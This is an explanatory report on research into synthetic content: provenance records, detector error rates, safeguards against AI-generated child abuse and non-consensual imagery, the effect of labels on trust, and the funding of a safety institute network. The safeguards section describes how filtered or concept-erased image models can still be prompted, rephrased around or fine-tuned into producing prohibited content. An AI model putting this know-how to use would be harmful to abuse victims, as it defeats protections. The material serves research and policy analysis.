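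C2PA records are lost more often than they are forged. The cryptography can expose tampering with a record but cannot prevent its removal. Many platforms discard metadata on upload, a screenshot creates a new file with no history, and software that does not support C2PA may save a copy without the record. The resulting file then looks like the great majority of files online, which have no record either.

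C2PA uses a "soft binding" to recover lost metadata. The hash ties a record to one exact file, whereas a soft binding ties it to anything that looks or sounds similar enough. It can be a watermark containing an identifier, or a fingerprint computed from the content's general appearance. If the metadata has disappeared, a viewer's software reads the watermark or computes the fingerprint, looks it up in a database and retrieves the original record. This is a more detailed version of the combination that NIST recommends. It suits watermarks because the 100 bits that many image marks carry are enough for an identifier but far too few for an editing history.

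Soft bindings have the weaknesses of watermarks and fingerprints. A rotation or regeneration that destroys the mark also breaks the link to the record. Similar images can have similar fingerprints, and someone who copies a watermark onto another picture could attach a genuine record to the wrong content. The software or the viewer therefore has to compare the retrieved record with the picture, which requires judgement and is much less certain than matching a hash.

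Hidden marks also make the privacy problem worse. Someone who shares a photograph of a protest can delete ordinary metadata before posting it, but that is no longer enough if a hidden mark lets anyone recover the record from a database. A C2PA record doesn't have to name a person, but a time, place or device can be enough to identify one. Restoring lost records more reliably gives people less control over what they reveal, and better engineering alone will not remove that conflict.

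The evidence on C2PA also differs in kind from the evidence on watermarks. Cryptographers understand signatures and hashes well, but it is uncertain how often records remain intact between camera and viewer. In 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes described adoption of such standards as "nascent, though growing" and noted a lack of systematic, realistic tests for transparency techniques in general. A useful test would follow the same files through popular apps and platforms and count how many still had a valid record at the end.

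### Detecting content without a mark

When content has neither a watermark nor a record, a detector can only examine the content itself. Developers usually train these detectors on examples of human and AI-generated material. This makes the detectors reactive, a criticism the members repeat. A detector learns the traces left by existing generators, and a new generator may leave different ones. Compression and editing can also remove the fine detail that an image detector relies on.

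The members describe detection tools as unreliable in many real situations, such as when a teacher is trying to decide whether a student wrote an essay. They note that most research on detecting synthetic text concerns English and a few other well-resourced languages, and they ask for more evaluation across languages and for test data that resembles what people encounter online. A tool's accuracy on its developer's own test set is therefore a poor guide to how well it works in practice. The test set may contain clean, full-length examples from known generators, while a moderator sees cropped screenshots and text that a person and a chatbot wrote together.

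Such errors can be concentrated in one group. The members cite Liang and colleagues (2023), who found this for people writing in a second language. Many text detectors treat predictable wording as a sign of AI, because language models favour likely words. Second-language writers tend to use common words and simple constructions, so detectors can mistake their honest work for AI text. A teacher who relies on an average error rate would not notice that the mistakes mostly affect particular students.

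Mohamed and Gubri found that watermark tests are not automatically fairer, even though their false alarm rate should depend on a random key and not on anyone's style. One token made up 21.5% of the tokens in their Tamil texts. If that token lands on the green list, ordinary human writing has far more green tokens than γ predicts, and the detector may flag it. They corrected for this by measuring the usual share of green tokens in 500 human-written texts for each language. Anyone who uses a watermark detector across languages would need to make a similar correction.

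### Why most flags can be wrong

When synthetic content is rare, most of the items flagged by even an accurate, unbiased detector can be genuine. Suppose a platform checks 10,000 items, of which 100 are synthetic. Its detector catches 90% of synthetic items and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. It will correctly flag 90 items and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 genuine ones, so only about 15% of the flagged items are synthetic.

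The false positive rate matters more here than the share of synthetic items the detector catches. The table applies the same arithmetic to some of the watermark results above, again with 100 synthetic items in 10,000:

| Test | Synthetic items caught | Genuine items flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector in the example | 90% | 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
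| STEAM after translation into Korean | 46% | 1% | 46 | 99 | 32% |
| STEAM after translation into Persian | 66% | 1% | 66 | 99 | 40% |
| Green-list watermark in untranslated English | 98.4% | 0.003% | 98 | 0.3 | Over 99% |

The watermark rows show results for the optimistic case where every synthetic item was marked. If only half were marked, the tests would catch half as many, with about the same number of false flags.

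The proportion of flags that are correct depends just as much on the share of content that is synthetic. If half of the 10,000 items are synthetic, the detector in the example makes 4,500 correct flags and 250 false ones, so about 95% of its flags are right. The same tool can be useful to an investigator looking at an account that already seems suspicious, but it can be harmful when a school runs it on every essay.

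This is a good argument for the members' proposal to combine content analysis with other information, such as patterns of posting. Suppose the platform in the example runs a second detector with the same accuracy and acts only when both agree. If their errors are independent, together they will correctly flag 81 items and wrongly flag about 25, so 77% of the flags will be right. But two text detectors that both mistake simple English for machine writing will make many of the same errors, so the second will help much less than in this calculation. A different kind of evidence, such as the account's history or a fact-checker's call to the supposed author, is more likely to reveal the first detector's mistakes.

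## Can AI models be kept from producing abusive imagery?

The agenda's first area is keeping AI models from producing abusive imagery, mainly child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Watermarks and detectors, by contrast, help people identify content that already exists.

AI-generated CSAM is growing quickly. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a UK government factsheet on the new law. The government puts the increase at 26,385%, which implies 13 videos in 2024. More thorough searching may explain part of that rise, but probably not most of it.

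Developers and platforms can filter the training data, suppress a concept in the trained model, refuse prompts, check outputs, and limit how images and models spread.

### Filtering the training data

Removing CSAM from the training data is not enough. An image model can combine things it has only seen separately, so one trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography may be able to produce abusive images without having seen one. Child-safety groups therefore advise developers to remove images of children from any dataset that includes adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have promised to follow the groups' recommendations.

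Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested whether filtering works. They first compared more than 20 automatic methods of finding children in captioned images. The best found 94% of them. If 50 million images in a dataset of a billion show children, that method would miss 3 million of them.

They then trained image models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of two public datasets. For legal and ethical reasons, they tested whether the models could produce a harmless substitute for CSAM, a child wearing glasses. Like CSAM, this image combines "child" with a second concept that the filter leaves in the data. Human raters judged whether each image showed a child with glasses and how old the child looked.

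Filtering made the images harder to produce, but it still took at most 12 prompts to get one with high probability. The children looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models, so filtering had weakened the models' representation of a child without removing it.

Creţu and colleagues measure protection by the number of attempts an attacker needs. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

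1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If each attempt has a probability r = 0.2 of success, an attacker has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts. Cutting r to 0.001 raises that number to about 3,000. Someone with their own copy of the model could still make that many attempts in about four hours, at five seconds per image. On a company's service, 3,000 suspicious requests would give staff plenty of opportunity to suspend the account.

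The filter also made the models worse at generating ordinary images, including those of playgrounds and of young women when the prompt was "woman" or "mother". Creţu and colleagues describe an earlier model whose developers had removed all pictures of people. It could not generate people, which prevents abusive imagery but also rules out much of what people want from an image generator.

For NCII, filtering sexual content out of the training data is more practical than filtering out adults, since few people would want a model that cannot draw adults. Stability AI tried a version of this with Stable Diffusion 2, leaving out images that software scored as highly likely to be explicit. Researchers later showed that the models could still produce explicit images.

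The glasses experiment used the architecture of early Stable Diffusion models, so the exact numbers may not apply to newer generators. But the ability to combine concepts is probably still a problem in newer generators, because people value image models for it.

### Erasing a concept from a trained model

Developers can also change a model after training it. Most image generators start from random noise and remove it step by step. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers that guide each step. In concept erasing, developers alter part of this system so that a prompt for the unwanted concept produces an image of something else.

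*SHIFT* (2026) describes several ways to keep a model from producing abusive imagery. In one, developers train the model to move away from what a frozen copy of the original would produce for an unwanted concept. In another, they redirect the concept towards a neutral alternative, so that a request for a nude figure might produce a clothed one. A third method calculates the change to the model's weights directly, without further training.

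The method in *TEA* (2026) erases a concept by retraining only the text encoder, which takes a few seconds, and it works with different image generators. The part that draws the image stays the same and can presumably still draw the concept, so the method is better suited to a company's own service than to a model that others can download and modify.

The main difficulty is erasing enough of a concept without erasing too much. According to *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026), thorough erasing often makes the model worse at producing other images, but after weaker erasing, the concept can return when someone rephrases the request. Nudity, for example, overlaps with swimming, sculpture and medicine, so removing everything related to it would spoil many harmless pictures. A narrow edit, however, leaves other ways to produce nude images.

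*VisualErase* (2026) describes how researchers have responded by editing more of the associations between words and images and by training against prompts designed to defeat the erasure. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* reports that its method, PARSE, removes concepts robustly without harming other images. That assessment comes from the method's own developers, and earlier techniques have often failed under new kinds of prompts. Many of those techniques were also designed for older architectures and work less well on current ones.

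No version of erasing can target NCII precisely, because of the consent problem that the Center for Democracy & Technology had raised with NIST. A developer can suppress nudity or a particular celebrity's likeness, but "without consent" is not a visual concept that can be erased.

### Refusing prompts and checking outputs

The next two layers are outside the model. A prompt filter refuses requests that appear to be for prohibited material, and an output classifier examines the finished image before the user sees it. The classifier can catch a harmful image that resulted from an innocent-looking prompt, but like any detector, it misses some harmful images and blocks some harmless ones.

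*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares two image generators from 2022. OpenAI kept one of them, DALL-E 2, on its own servers, filtered explicit images out of the training data, and screened prompts and outputs. It also required users to register and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers still got DALL-E 2 to produce some explicit images, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone successfully used it to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) of particular people at scale.

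Stability AI released Stable Diffusion for anyone to download, with a licence and an output classifier. Users could easily switch the classifier off, and nobody could effectively enforce the licence. Modified versions became common tools for making non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

This comparison is informative, but it cannot show how much each layer contributed, because the two releases differed in training data, safeguards and access.

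Keeping a model on a company's servers does not guarantee safety either. Asianet Newsable's *UK Govt Vows to Close AI Loophole* reports that the British government intervened after people shared non-consensual intimate images on Grok, xAI's chatbot, and that the function was then removed. A company can change a hosted model for all its users at once, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

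### Harmless inputs with a harmful result

Prompt filters are weakest when the request includes an image. If separate filters check the text and the image, each may pass its input even though the two together request something abusive. In its agenda, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes asks for research on this problem but cites no study that measures it, so this is the least developed of the agenda's three topics on safeguards.

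One response is to assess the text and image together, which requires a classifier that can detect how they relate. Another is to check the output, so that a photo-editing service, for example, could refuse to return any sexual image based on an uploaded picture of a real person. The service would not have to determine whether that person consented, but it would block some lawful uses and would still need a classifier that reliably recognises sexual content.

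### Limiting distribution

Controls on distribution apply regardless of which model made an image. Many platforms already use hash-matching, which checks uploads against databases of fingerprints like those in NIST's survey, so moderators do not have to look at the material again. But a newly generated image has no fingerprint in the database until someone finds and reports it.

In November 2026, Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, published measures intended to address this gap. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material*, certain services would have to use automated tools to look for previously unknown CSAM. If Parliament approves them, the duties should take effect from early 2027. They could limit the spread of an image but would not affect someone who makes images on a private computer and never uploads them.

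Websites that distribute AI models can intervene earlier by removing models that people have adapted to depict a particular person or to produce abusive imagery. Kamachee and colleagues consider these sites an important bottleneck because a few of them supply many users. But at least one archive exists to preserve models and content that moderators might remove.

### Do safeguards survive fine-tuning?

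When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can run the model without the developer's prompt filter or output classifier. They can also fine-tune it to restore abilities the developer removed.

Creţu and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on 1,000 ordinary images of children. Afterwards, the models needed roughly as many prompts as the unfiltered ones to produce a child wearing glasses, and the children looked only two years older than those from the unfiltered models. Fine-tuning could restore this ability even when the original filter had removed every image of a child. They conclude that current child filtering gives limited protection to models that companies keep private and none to openly released ones.

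Fine-tuning also enables much of the abuse in practice. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a study of a large model-sharing site, found that 80% of the models tagged "Celebrity" were LoRA adapters, small add-on files that change a model's output without full retraining. It identifies cheap fine-tuning as the apparent main cause of the rapid growth in such models, which overwhelmingly target women.

Kamachee and colleagues still think safeguards on open models are worthwhile. They argue that small obstacles prevent a meaningful amount of harm, and that developers who release capable video models without filtering or other protections foreseeably contribute to abuse. To support this, they searched a model-sharing site and its archive for variants of ten popular open video models. One model family accounted for 41% of the results for ordinary variants and 62% of those for sexual ones, while another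 accounted for 13.6% and 0.7%.

Misuse is therefore not simply proportional to popularity. But the figures don't show that safeguards caused the difference, because the models also differ in quality and in how easily people can adapt them. The figures also cover sexual content in general, which Kamachee and colleagues use as a stand-in for NCII.

The two positions can be reconciled. Creţu and colleagues consider an attacker who is willing to fine-tune a model, while Kamachee and colleagues are also concerned with people who will use whatever is easiest. A filter that completely fails to stop the attacker can still reduce the number of other people who produce abusive imagery, at least until someone shares a modified version that requires no skill to use. A well-protected new model prevents little abuse if an older unprotected one is just as good, so safeguards matter most while the technology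 is still improving quickly, as video generation was in 2025.

Developers can also use tamper-resistant training, in which they simulate fine-tuning attacks while training the model and adjust it so that the attacks achieve little. Creţu and colleagues suggest that an open model should count as secure only if adapting it for abuse takes about as much effort as training a model from scratch. The adaptation methods they examined take less than an hour. Training that raised the time to several weeks would still fall well short of this standard, but it would deter many casual users.

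Open release also helps safety research. Outsiders who want to study concept erasing need to change a model's weights, which companies rarely allow with private models.

### Who is allowed to test?

Much of this evidence is indirect because someone who prompts a model to test whether it will produce CSAM may commit a serious offence if it does. Kamachee and colleagues also mention ethical barriers and social taboos, which limit open research even on legal sexual content.

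Substitutes such as the child wearing glasses avoid the legal problem and can show whether a model combines two concepts, but they cannot test safeguards that respond only to sexual content. Those safeguards may be the most important ones in a commercial product.

Companies, which do much of the work on safeguards, face the same legal difficulty. In the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), the Home Office said that the law either prevented companies from testing whether their models could produce CSAM, NCII or extreme pornography, or exposed them to significant legal risk if they tried. Developers therefore could not tell when a safeguard had failed or whether a fix had worked.

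The government proposed a solution in November 2025, an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. The bill already allowed ministers to authorise tests for CSAM, and the amendment extended this power to cover extreme pornography and NCII (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*). The amendment became part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026.

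The relevant sections have been in force since 29 June 2026, but they do not themselves protect testers. Ministers must first make regulations that create the defence, with Parliament's approval, and the Secretary of State must then authorise the people who will do the testing. The regulations can set conditions, make it an offence to break them, and provide for fees to recover the government's costs.

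The Act does not guarantee that academics will be authorised to run tests. If ministers authorise only developers and government bodies, the tests could improve commercial safeguards without producing the independent research that the Network's members want. The defence also covers only offences under UK law, so an institute in Canada or Australia that joined a shared test would still need permission under its own country's laws.

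## How do synthetic content and labels affect public trust?

Apart from abusive imagery, synthetic content does most of its harm by influencing what viewers believe. The agenda's third area covers how such content spreads, how it affects trust, and how people use labels. In 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes acknowledged that "we have very little understanding" of the effect on public trust. Researchers have since learned a good deal about labels but less about trust.

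### How much synthetic content people see

Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of online content that is synthetic. Researchers measure it for particular platforms and subjects, and they judge what is synthetic by using detection software or by inspecting the content themselves.

*Synthetic Politics* (2025) estimates that about 12% of images and 1% of texts in election posts on X were AI-generated. A tenth of the people who shared AI images accounted for 80% of them. A detector with a 1% false alarm rate could produce the text figure even if none of the texts were synthetic.

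For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in late August 2026, and three of the researchers examined a random sample of 500. Of these, 400 came from searches for terms such as "flood", "war" and "trump". The three judged 43 of the 400, or 11%, to be deepfakes, meaning realistic generated or manipulated content that could pass as authentic. Only 14 of the 43 carried an AI label.

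The search terms and the platforms' recommendations shaped the sample, so the 11% is not a rate for whole platforms. It is probably too low even for the sample, because the annotators counted a post as synthetic only if they saw clear signs, and five posts they had marked as genuine or unclear turned out to have an AI label. The study has not yet been peer reviewed.

Looking closely doesn't always reveal whether an image is AI-generated. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) asked 165 people to tell AI images from real photographs. They were right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing, although he had chosen difficult cases. AI imagery is also far less common in Instagram's search results than in TikTok's, according to *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025).

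*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) covers more than 150,000 posts on X with Community Notes, the corrections that users write and rate. AI-generated posts went viral disproportionately often, mostly through passive engagement rather than discussion. Users took longer to report them but agreed faster once someone had. Every post had attracted a note, so the results describe content that someone thought misleading and may not hold for synthetic content in general.

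### What labels do to belief

The most informative experiment on image labels is in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025). In it, 1,354 people in the US and the EU saw 24 social media posts, each pairing a claim with an image. Half the claims were true, half the images were AI-generated, and the posts included every combination of the two. One group saw no labels, another saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image, and the last saw labels that were wrong on a third of the posts.

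Compared with the group without labels, the two groups with labels changed their judgements as follows:

| Image | Claim | Effect of having labels |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | False | Participants believed it less often |
| AI-generated | True | Participants believed it less often |
| Human-made | False | Participants believed it more often |
| Human-made | True | No detectable difference |

Only the first row shows the effect that supporters of labelling hope for, and it was small. Participants correctly rejected a false claim with an AI image 82.1% of the time without a label and 84.9% with one. The other changes suggest that people think the label judges whether the claim is true, when it only describes how the image was made.

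To separate discernment from a general habit of answering "false", Höltervennhoff and colleagues used a measure called sensitivity:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of true claims that a participant accepts, and F is the share of false claims they accept. The function z converts each share to a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who accepts true and false claims equally often has a d′ of 0. The average d′ was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. For someone who favours neither answer, that is roughly a drop from 59% to 58% correct. The drop is tiny and only just statistically significant, but there is no sign that labels made people better at telling true from false.

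The third row of the table is more worrying because it means that unlabelled content gained unwarranted credibility. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect and first found it with fact-checking warnings. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), it persists even when researchers explain to participants how the warnings work. However, Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that Altay and Gilardi did not find a similar effect when they tested AI labels on text headlines. If the effect does hold for images, a platform that labels a third of its deepfakes may make the other two thirds more convincing.

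AI labels also lower belief in text. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports this effect in a nationally representative sample of UK adults, with no significant difference between one-sided and balanced texts. But in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read arguments about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, and found them about as persuasive whether they were labeled as written by an AI model, labeled as written by a human expert, or not labeled. These results are compatible because readers can weigh an argument without caring who wrote it. This is less true of photographs, which persuade largely because a camera recorded the scene.

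These experiments all probably overstate how much people notice labels. Höltervennhoff and colleagues told participants about the labelling system beforehand and put the label in the corner of the image. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that on real platforms, 60% of Instagram's AI labels and 82% of YouTube's were directly visible, while the rest were in a description that takes a click or two to open. In focus groups that Höltervennhoff and colleagues held before their experiment, some of the 18 participants had never heard of AI labels.

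Earlier research cited in the paper found that people understand the label "AI generated" correctly but take "deepfake" or "manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead them. Even so, about 76% of the participants who saw labels wanted them on real platforms.

### When does a retouched photograph become "AI-generated"?

A label with two settings also has to put every edited picture in one of two categories. For example, a news photographer might take a genuine picture of a minister at a rally, then open it in an editing program with AI tools to brighten it, smooth the minister's skin, and erase a protester from the background.

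Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2026, which Rijsbosch and colleagues used for their study, cropping, colour adjustment and minor technical corrections are standard edits, so brightening the picture does not make it AI-manipulated. Changes to its meaning or substance do, such as removing objects or modifying faces. Erasing the protester clearly counts as manipulation. Smoothing the skin probably does too, although many people would call it ordinary retouching. Goodman, Williams and Hendrix (2025) report in *Synthetic Media Policy* that experts at a 2024 roundtable in Washington thought the public might well be divided on this kind of edit.

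Whether the photographer must label her picture depends on the platform. Instagram requires users to disclose realistic AI video and audio but not still images, so she could post the picture there without a label. TikTok requires disclosure of realistic content that is "significantly edited", so she would have to decide whether her picture qualifies. X has no such requirement. Instagram's owner, Meta, used to mark pictures "Made with AI" automatically, but users complained that their images were falsely flagged. It changed the wording to "AI Info", which is harder to dispute but tells viewers much less.

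The use of AI is arguably the wrong test for labeling this picture. If the photographer had removed the protester by hand, viewers would be just as misled, and Rijsbosch and colleagues read the EU's rules for platforms as covering that case too. She could also have cropped the protester out, a standard edit that needs no label anywhere. A note such as "photograph, one person removed" would help a viewer more than "real" or "AI-generated", and a C2PA editing history could supply it if the record survived. Some focus group participants proposed separate labels for edited and generated images, though one worried that this would make the system too complicated.

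### The liar's dividend

Convincing fakes also help people who want to deny something real. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the "liar's dividend" in 2019. Once everyone knows that recordings can be faked, a person caught on a genuine one can claim it is fake. According to an essay from the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, their theory implies that teaching the public about deepfakes makes such denials more believable.

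Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested the idea in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Most participants read text reports of real political scandals, and about 3,500 saw video. Some then read a statement in which the politician falsely called the story fake. In one version, the politician stressed that nobody can know what to believe any more, and in another, the politician blamed opponents and appealed to supporters.

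When the scandal was reported in text, both versions won the politician more support than silence or an apology did, and they worked across party lines. They mostly failed when the scandal was on video, though in one study blaming opponents still helped. Fact-checking could eliminate the gains.

Some of the results fit the theory poorly. The false claims did not consistently reduce belief in the scandal, so some participants may have welcomed an excuse to keep supporting a politician they thought guilty. A claim of fakery was at least as effective as a plain denial, but it is unclear how much the mention of deepfakes added. Schiff and colleagues also expected trust in the media to fall, but generally found no such effect. Their finding about video is the most likely to become outdated, because video generators have improved greatly since they published it in February 2024.

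*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) considers a commander before the International Criminal Court who claims that the voice giving an unlawful order in a video is cloned. This challenge can have procedural value for the defence even if the judges eventually reject it.

The obvious remedy is to sign genuine recordings, but that has a cost for everyone who doesn't. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines the dividend on an unsigned recording as a probability:

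1 − P(genuine | unsigned)

Suppose 100 recordings of politicians are circulating, none of them signed, and 20 are fake. A viewer who knows nothing else should give a denial a 20% chance of being true. Now suppose cameras sign 60 of the 80 genuine recordings. Those 60 become much harder to deny, but 20 of the 40 unsigned recordings are fake, so a denial of any unsigned one now has a 50% chance of being true.

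### Outside the rich countries

People with older phones, or people who would be endangered by a record of their identity or location, may well be the ones left with unsigned recordings. The human rights organisation WITNESS has worked on this problem since at least 2021, when it described its role in assessing how C2PA's specification could cause harm or be misused. The Network's members cite that work as an initial investigation.

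Help with checking suspicious content is scarce. Experts at the Washington roundtable counted roughly half a dozen groups doing advanced media forensics in the United States, a handful in Italy, and fewer in other democracies. In their agenda, the network's members mention WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which brings journalists and fact-checkers into the detection process, but they cite no figures on how many cases it has handled or how often it reached a firm answer.

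Sudan provides rare evidence of how people respond during a war to claims that a real recording is fake. In 2023, a leaked recording caught the politician Mubarak Ardol and others making damaging remarks. He said that AI had produced it, but it was authentic. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, analysed 105 of the most-liked comments on his statement and found that 91% rejected the claim and 2% accepted it. Many commenters pointed to inside jokes, local slang and overlapping voices that they thought AI could not imitate. That argument was reasonable in 2023, but it weakens as voice cloning improves.

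Mohamed also studied a fake that had circulated online, a cloned recording of Sudan's army chief apparently discussing attacks on civilians. Of 106 comments, 82% distrusted the post and 9% trusted it, but only about a tenth of the reasons she identified for distrust had to do with AI. The most common reason was suspicion of the man who posted it. Some commenters accepted the recording as real and defended what the general seemed to say. Most commenters were right to distrust the post but did so for political reasons, which would not help them recognize a fake that suited their side. Popular comments on X are also a poor guide to Sudanese public opinion.

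Doubt about a video can be dangerous even when the video is real. In January 2019, Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, appeared in a video after months out of sight. According to *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (2021), soldiers who believed the video was fake attempted a coup, although Bongo later confirmed it was real.

### Is the damage to trust overstated?

That paper is mainly about a deepfake disaster that was repeatedly predicted before the 2020 US election but did not happen. The known deepfake cases from the two previous years were isolated or anecdotal.

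Some political scientists expected this. According to Schiff and colleagues, they argue that false news is a small part of what most people read, that it mainly reaches committed partisans, and that a single story has little influence among all the other information people receive. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* accepts this about voters but concludes that the harm lies in giving people an excuse to disbelieve genuine content.

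Some label research supports that view. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite a review of 67 papers which found that people are more prone to doubt true news than to believe false news, and their own participants showed the same tendency. If excessive doubt is the bigger problem, warning people about fakes could increase that doubt, and certifying genuine material may help more than flagging synthetic material.

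However, much of the sceptics' evidence concerns written stories from 2016 to 2020, when making a convincing fake video took skill and money. The experiments are also short. Schiff and colleagues found that one false denial did not reduce trust in the media, but they could not show what happens after hundreds of them. A decline in opinion polls would not settle the question either, because trust in the media can fall for many reasons unrelated to AI. A better test would follow the same people for several years, record how much synthetic content and how many false denials they encounter, and measure whether their trust in genuine reporting changes.

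## Where did the $11 million come from, and what did it pay for?

The money came from six donors, three of them governments, who made separate commitments as the Network launched in November 2024. Each donor kept its own share and chose what to spend it on. The Network had no secretariat that could have collected the money or tracked it.

### The six pledges

NIST set out the terms of each pledge in its fact sheet. The table totals the pledges in millions of US dollars. One column counts a single year of each annual pledge, and the other counts every year the donor specified.

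| Donor | What the donor promised to support | One year | All specified years |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAID, the US foreign aid agency | Safe and responsible AI in partner countries, "including" research on synthetic content | 3.80 | 3.80 |
| CSIRO, Australia's national science agency | Research on identifying and mitigating the risks, at A$2.2 million a year with no end date | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| South Korea | Research and development on detecting, preventing and mitigating the risks, for four years | 1.80 | 7.20 |
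| Knight Foundation, an American philanthropy | Scholarship aligned with the agenda | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| AI Safety Fund, backed by AI developers and philanthropies | Work in support of the agenda, with a focus on safeguards in AI models and systems | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Omidyar Network, an American philanthropy | Work in support of the agenda, from its 2025 funding | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Total | | 11.27 | 16.67 |

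The announced figure of "more than $11 million" fits the one-year total, so NIST apparently counted only one of the four years of Korean funding. That was cautious, since the money for the other three years would have to come from later Korean budgets. Including all of USAID's $3.8 million was generous, because the agency had promised only that research on synthetic content would be among the things it supported. Without USAID, the one-year total is $7.47 million.

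Even the full amount was modest, only a little more than CSIS's estimate of what a typical AI safety institute spent in a year.

Only three of the Network's ten members pledged money. Canada, which led the agenda with Australia, did not, and neither did the UK, whose institute had by far the largest budget. Canada later funded related work, including a project on protecting courts from synthetic evidence. *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence* (Brooks, 2025) reports that the project receives $700,000 over two years.

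Researchers had no single place to apply for the $11 million, though early coverage made the money sound more unified than it was. Jackson (2024), in *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*, wrote that more than $11 million "was allocated" to research into AI-generated content. SIIA, an American software trade association, described the three governments as having "joined forces" with philanthropic organisations.

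It is also unclear how much of the money was new. NIST wrote that the donors had acted "in response to" the agenda, but it also wrote that CSIRO "is investing" its A$2.2 million annually, which could equally describe an existing research programme. Governments often include existing spending in announcements like this, which isn't dishonest but funds no additional research.

### USAID

USAID designated its $3.8 million for the US fiscal year from October 2024 to September 2025. It was the largest pledge on the one-year count, about a third of the total.

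USAID had roughly two months under normal conditions to act on the $3.8 million designation before President Trump took office in January 2025 and ordered a pause in foreign aid. His administration dismantled the agency over the following months. Designating money for a purpose does not award it to anyone, and NIST named no project or recipient. Any awards USAID signed in those two months could also have been cancelled later. The $3.8 million is therefore weak evidence that USAID paid for any research on synthetic content.

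If the money was lost, the agenda's topic of effects outside the Global North would have lost funding, because none of the other five donors had promised to spend its share in poorer countries.

### Australia

The most visible Australian work on the subject since the pledge is a study of deepfake detectors by CSIRO and Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea. CSIRO announced in a news release, *Research reveals major vulnerabilities in deepfake detectors* (13 March 2025), that none of 16 leading detectors could reliably identify real-world deepfakes. The announcement came four months after the San Francisco meeting, and the study deals with one of the agenda's central topics, so it looks like an early result of the A$2.2 million a year.

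The dates do not support that. *SoK* (Le, Kim and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind the release, first appeared online in January 2024, ten months before the pledge. It acknowledges partial support from nine grants that the Korean government made through IITP, its funding body for information technology research. The grants' reference numbers carry years from 2019 to 2024. The paper names no Australian grant, although CSIRO presumably paid its own staff. CSIRO's release mentions neither the pledge nor the Network.

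The study was not a result of the San Francisco commitments, whether the A$2.2 million was existing or new money. If it was CSIRO's existing budget for this kind of work, some of it may well have supported the study, but the study would have gone ahead without any pledge. If the money was new, it came too late to support the study.

The money more likely paid for later CSIRO work. In the release, researcher Kristen Moore said the team was developing detectors that combine audio, text, images and metadata. The members later requested something similar in the agenda, and the timing fits. But CSIRO does not appear to have published what the annual A$2.2 million pays for, so the connection is a guess.

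### South Korea

South Korea made the largest pledge over its full term, $7.2 million, and NIST expected the money to flow through the programme of the Korea AI Safety Institute. The institute's *AI Safety Research* lists technologies for detecting and managing deepfakes and other synthetic media among its research topics.

In November 2024, the institute's director told Asia Business Daily that Korea had "already allocated a budget for deepfake countermeasures next year" and that the institute would run safety evaluations on the subject. That budget may be the first instalment of the pledge, $1.8 million. If so, the government had probably planned the spending before announcing it in San Francisco.

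The identification is uncertain because several Korean agencies were funding deepfake research at about the same time. A police programme is the easiest to confuse with the pledge. According to The Korea Times (2024), the National Police Agency planned to spend 2.7 billion won, about $2 million, in 2025 on technology to detect deepfakes in digital sex crimes, and 9.1 billion won over three years. At the same exchange rate, the three-year total is about $6.7 million, close to the pledge's $7.2 million. But the police plan came from a different agency than the pledge and covered a different number of years, and the police announced it in September, two months before the San Francisco meeting.

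South Korea's data protection regulator also had its own funding. Biometric Update's *South Korea data regulator funds deepfake detection, investigates DeepSeek* reports that a 2025 supplementary budget was to pay for a system that identifies personal information in images and videos.

A working group on deepfake research might have coordinated some of this work. According to Digital Today, its members include the safety institute, an electronics research institute, and the internet companies Kakao and Naver. The group meets every six months and collects the needs of ministries and institutions, which help determine the next year's research tasks. Funding these projects would be a sensible use of the pledge, but nothing shows that the pledge paid for any the group discussed.

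Korea was clearly spending on the problem, and its police alone planned to spend more in 2025 than the country had promised the Network per year. Nobody outside the government can easily tell whether the $1.8 million came on top of these programmes or was one of them under another name. The pledge has four years to run, and a list of projects with their budgets would show whether the money is new.

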